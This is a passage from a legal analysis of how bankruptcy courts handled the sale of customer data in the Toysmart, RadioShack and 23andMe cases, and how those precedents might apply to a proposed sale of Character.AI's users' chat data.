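The state laws restricted transfers to another "person" or a "third party". Judge Walsh decided that a company's own subsidiary was neither for this purpose. He reasoned that if the laws covered everyone technically separate from the company, the company would need every customer's consent before a new employee could handle genetic data. The second step did not require consent because the laws did not regulate who could own a genetic-testing company.

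The states complained that the company had changed only the form of the deal to avoid asking its customers. Judge Walsh conceded in his written opinion that the argument was not "preposterous", but it didn't change his reading of the statutes.

He then weighed the circumstances of the sale. TTAM would pay $302.5 million in cash, and most of the main creditors were people affected by the data breach who had few other ways to get compensation. Customers would deal with the same business and employees under the same privacy policy. Against the sale, some customers who disliked it could not delete their accounts because they had lost their login details, ignored their email or died. TTAM might also later change the business or suffer its own breach.

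Judge Walsh also declined to impose the opt-in consent that Richards had recommended, for three reasons:

1. The change for customers was too small to justify it, since the business, employees, leaders and policies would be familiar.
2. TTAM might not complete the purchase. Wojcicki had testified that losing the customers in California and Texas alone would cost the company about three years of growth.
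3. The company could avoid the requirement by giving TTAM ownership through a reorganization plan. The data would then stay with the same company, so the plan would not need customers' consent. It could cost $20 million or more and would leave out the buyer's extra privacy promises.

The judge did not decide whether he had the power to impose opt-in consent when no law required it. He refused to make TTAM act in customers' best interests whenever it used their data, because he could not create a system for interpreting and enforcing such a broad duty. Judge Shannon would face the same difficulty if the states asked for a general duty to protect Character.AI's users.

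California tried to stop the sale during its appeal. Judge Walsh refused because customers "remain free to delete their accounts and data at any time", according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025). A federal appeals court also declined to stop the sale, which closed in July, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward* by Paul, Weiss, 23andMe's law firm. California dropped its appeal in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025).

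The states in Character.AI's case may have just as little time. Bankruptcy rules normally delay a sale for 14 days after the judge approves it, but the judge can shorten the delay. Judge Walsh cut it to 10 days. If Judge Shannon approved Character.AI's sale on December 8 and kept the full 14 days, the states would have until December 22 to persuade a court to delay the sale further.

### Conditions in the three cases

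The Toysmart column shows the July 2000 settlement, although nobody bought the list on those terms.

| Condition | Toysmart | RadioShack | 23andMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of data | Children's data collected without parental consent | Most customer data | None |
| Opt-in consent | Only for later material changes to the privacy policy | None | None for the sale; a limited rule on access to some Alaskans' data |
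| Opt-out | None | One week for customers whose email addresses would transfer | No separate opt-out, but customers could delete their accounts before closing |
| Deletion | Seller destroys the excluded children's data | Seller destroys the excluded data | Customers have a permanent right to delete their data |
| Buyer bound by the old policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on resale | Through the old promise never to share | Buyer may not resell the data | Limits on later mergers, bankruptcy transactions and sales |
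| Qualified buyer | A company in a related market that takes over the seller's obligations | No formal test | No formal test, but many states' support depended on the buyer's identity |

All three arrangements required the buyer to follow the old privacy policy, but none required customers to opt in to the sale itself. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November does not require the buyer to follow the old policy.

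These cases are only guides to what Judge Shannon might do. The Toysmart and RadioShack terms came from settlements, and under the 23andMe order, the findings on customer data have "no precedential value". The company's lawyers can still cite Judge Walsh's separate opinion for its reasoning, but the states can use that clause to argue that his approval depended on the facts of the 23andMe sale.

### Where the comparison with Character.AI fails

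RadioShack's agreement required removing certain fields from customer records. Character.AI's chats are free text, so the company can use this method to remove whole accounts but not particular subjects.

DNA is a closer comparison in one respect, because both DNA and chats can expose people other than the customer. The states objected that 23andMe's records revealed information about customers' relatives, who had never consented. The 23andMe solution, a right to delete one's own account, does not protect people exposed by someone else's chats.

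The earlier cases also offer little guidance on finding children who did not admit their age. Toysmart's agreement covered children's data that the company could presumably identify, and RadioShack and 23andMe served mainly adults. A right to opt out or delete data wouldn't solve this problem, because a 13-year-old may not understand the notice or want to delete the chats.

The largest difference from the earlier cases is the buyer. Each of those cases ended with a deal involving someone who already had a stake in the failed company: Toysmart's majority owner, a subsidiary of RadioShack's largest shareholder, and 23andMe's co-founder. Smirks and Pangs has no such history. Under a Toysmart-style test, it might promise to take over the old obligations, but as a newly formed company it could not show that it already worked in a related market.

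Two of Judge Walsh's reasons in the 23andMe ruling apply less well to Character.AI, which weakens the ruling as an argument against opt-in consent for its users. His first reason was that customers would hardly notice the change, but many of Character.AI's staff may leave for Disney, and the November contract would end its old privacy promises at closing. His third reason depended on a ready alternative that needed no consent, and Character Technologies has not publicly proposed one. The risk that the buyer will abandon the purchase is still a serious objection to requiring consent.
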